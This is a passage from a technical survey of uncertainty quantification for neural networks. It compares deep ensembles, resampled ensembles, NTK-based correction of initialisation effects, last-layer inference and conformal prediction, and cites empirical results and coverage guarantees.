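|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks with different seeds | Start and data order | The average prediction for this data set | None as an interval for the true average outcome |
| Ensembles on resampled data | Data and seeds | The average outcome, if the network has no bias | None for networks in general |
| Noise-corrected wide networks | Data, after removing the effect of the start | The prediction of an ideal network with unlimited data | In the limit, for very wide networks trained without SGD noise |
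| Last layer only | Data, with the other layers fixed | The average outcome, if the learned features are right | In the limit, given the features |
| Conformal prediction | Data, including the new outcome | One new outcome | At any sample size, on average over inputs |

### Ensembles and resampled ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that differ only in their random seeds. Because the networks are trained on the same data, the spread of their predictions leaves out the variability from sampling the data. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much it leaves out.

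They trained one ensemble on the full data set, then randomly reweighted the training examples many times and trained an ensemble on each reweighted version. With 25 networks per ensemble, this takes 650 networks. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much knowing the parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the label. For small uncertainties, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the predictions. The table gives the average of each quantity relative to the part of the uncertainty due to the random seed in the reweighted runs.

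| Data set | Training examples | Data part | Estimate from an ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50,000 | 11% | 98% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1.28 million | 30% | 92% |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 900 | 66% | 84% |
| AG News, news articles | 120,000 | 37% | 88% |

Jain and Bates conclude that training randomness contributes more to prediction variance than the data does, and that ensembles capture it. This is true of a single network's prediction, but the data can contribute more to the variance of an ensemble's average prediction, because averaging 25 networks divides the variance from training randomness by 25. On CIFAR-10, this leaves about 4% of a single network's variance, compared with 11% from the data, which the spread between the networks does not measure. In the wide networks of Neal and colleagues, the data contributed more even without averaging.

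Jain and Bates prove that the resampling estimate is correct in the limit if the model is correct and its parameters are identifiable. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Their results also don't guarantee coverage, because mutual information measures uncertainty but doesn't provide an interval.

Resampling can produce intervals directly. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) trains ensemble members on separate parts of the data or on bootstrap samples, and combines them with fitted weights. In a test with normal data, the intervals contained the true value too rarely with small ensembles and reached the correct coverage with 16 members. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) uses ensembles within a bootstrap to remove the extra variance from random optimisation, and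 finds that 100 networks are enough. This method requires the network's predictions to be unbiased or consistent.

That assumption matters because neither changing the seed nor resampling the data reveals an error that all the networks share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, fitted an ensemble to a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left of its range and is nearly flat on the right. Regularisation made all the networks miss the oscillations in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were most wrong, and its estimate of the noise there was too high. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no existing method captures this bias, because measuring it would require knowing the truth.

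### Removing the effect of the start from wide networks

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, avoid large ensembles by computing the effect of the random start and subtracting it. They rely on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which shows that a sufficiently wide network behaves during training almost like a linear model in its weights. Let s be the function that the network computes before training. After training on outcomes y, the prediction for an input x is

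s(x) + k(x)(y − s),

where k(x) is a row of weights on the n observations that does not depend on the start. Inside the bracket, s stands for the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs.

The user then trains a second network from the same initial weights with every outcome set to zero. Its prediction is s(x) − k(x)s. Subtracting it from the first prediction leaves k(x)y, which does not depend on the initial weights. Removing that dependence would otherwise take an infinitely large ensemble. In a regression with two inputs and 1,024 observations, this corrected prediction had about an eighth of the mean squared error of a single network, and half that of an ensemble of five.

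The remaining variability comes from the data. Huang and colleagues measure it with a t-interval from a few batches of the data or with the few-resample bootstrap, using the corrected prediction in place of the SGD estimate. Either method can work with as few as four networks, but the interval is then very wide.

They tested both on a sum of sines with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 observations. Over 100 repetitions per setting, the nominal 95% intervals for the function's value at one input covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time with batching and 97% to 100% with the bootstrap. Intervals from dropout, a Bayesian approximation that randomly switches off units, covered it 86% to 99% of the time.

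The intervals were long, however. With two inputs and 128 observations, the batching interval had an average length of 0.044. The networks were much less accurate on this problem than a quadratic regression would be. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001 and the function is nearly quadratic over the range of the inputs, so a quadratic regression would give an interval shorter than 0.001.

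Coverage is exact in the limit under assumptions that exclude SGD. The assumptions are that the network is wide enough for the linear approximation to hold, and that training follows the gradient on the full data set in infinitely small steps until it converges. The starting weights are then the only source of training randomness. With SGD, the order of the data adds randomness that the second network does not reproduce exactly. The interval is for the prediction that the same procedure would give with unlimited data. That prediction equals the true average outcome only if the network can represent that outcome and the penalty has no lasting effect.

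### Inference on the last layer

In *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026) take a simpler approach. They train the whole network in the usual way, then freeze every layer except the last, which is an ordinary regression on the features that the frozen layers compute. They refit the last layer by maximum likelihood on the full training data until the gradient is zero, and invert the Hessian for its few parameters. Given the features, the estimates are asymptotically normal, and standard errors for predictions can be calculated from them.

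In one example, da Silva and colleagues model the body mass index of 7,294 Dutch boys as a function of age. The network has hidden layers of 24 and 2 units and four outputs, which makes 110 parameters. The intervals account for uncertainty in the last 12. They recommend keeping the last hidden layer to at most about four units to limit overfitting when they refit it without a penalty.

The theorem holds with the features fixed, but the user learned them from the same data. Different data or a different seed would have produced different features, and the interval doesn't include the variation from either source. How much this matters depends on the model. In the ab problem, freezing a and refitting b still gives the correct standard error of 0.02 for the product.

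The omission is serious in another small model. Suppose that y = b·max(x − t, 0) plus noise of variance 1, where x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the true values are b = 1 and t = 0. The kink t stands in for a deeper layer and b for the last layer. The inverse Fisher information for the two parameters together has diagonal entries of 24 for b and 8 for t. If the user freezes t at its estimate, the formula for b alone gives 6 instead of 24. The reported standard error of b is then half the true one, and a nominal 95% interval for b has about 67% coverage. The understatement is larger for the prediction at x = 0.1, close to the kink, where the reported standard error is about a tenth of the true one and coverage is about 16%.

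### Intervals for a new outcome

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the network, because its intervals cover a new outcome instead of an average. In its simplest form, the user trains the network on part of the data and computes the absolute prediction error on each of, say, 999 held-out observations. The interval for a new outcome is the prediction plus or minus the 950th smallest of these errors. If the new observation comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the interval contains the new outcome with probability 95%.

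*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) emphasises that this type of guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. It requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The starting weights, the data order and the flat directions do not affect the guarantee. A poorly trained network gives longer intervals with the same coverage.

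The coverage guarantee is an average over data sets and inputs. An interval with 95% coverage overall may have 99% coverage where outcomes are easy to predict and 80% where they are hard. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) proves a stronger guarantee for kernel estimators, that its intervals reach at least the nominal coverage with high probability in large samples. For deep networks, it proves only that coverage is correct in the limit and conjectures the stronger guarantee.

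Conformal intervals also do not replace a standard error. After 10,000 observations in the mean problem with normal data, a 95% conformal interval for one new outcome is about 1 ± 3.9 and does not get shorter with more data, while the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 1 ± 0.039.
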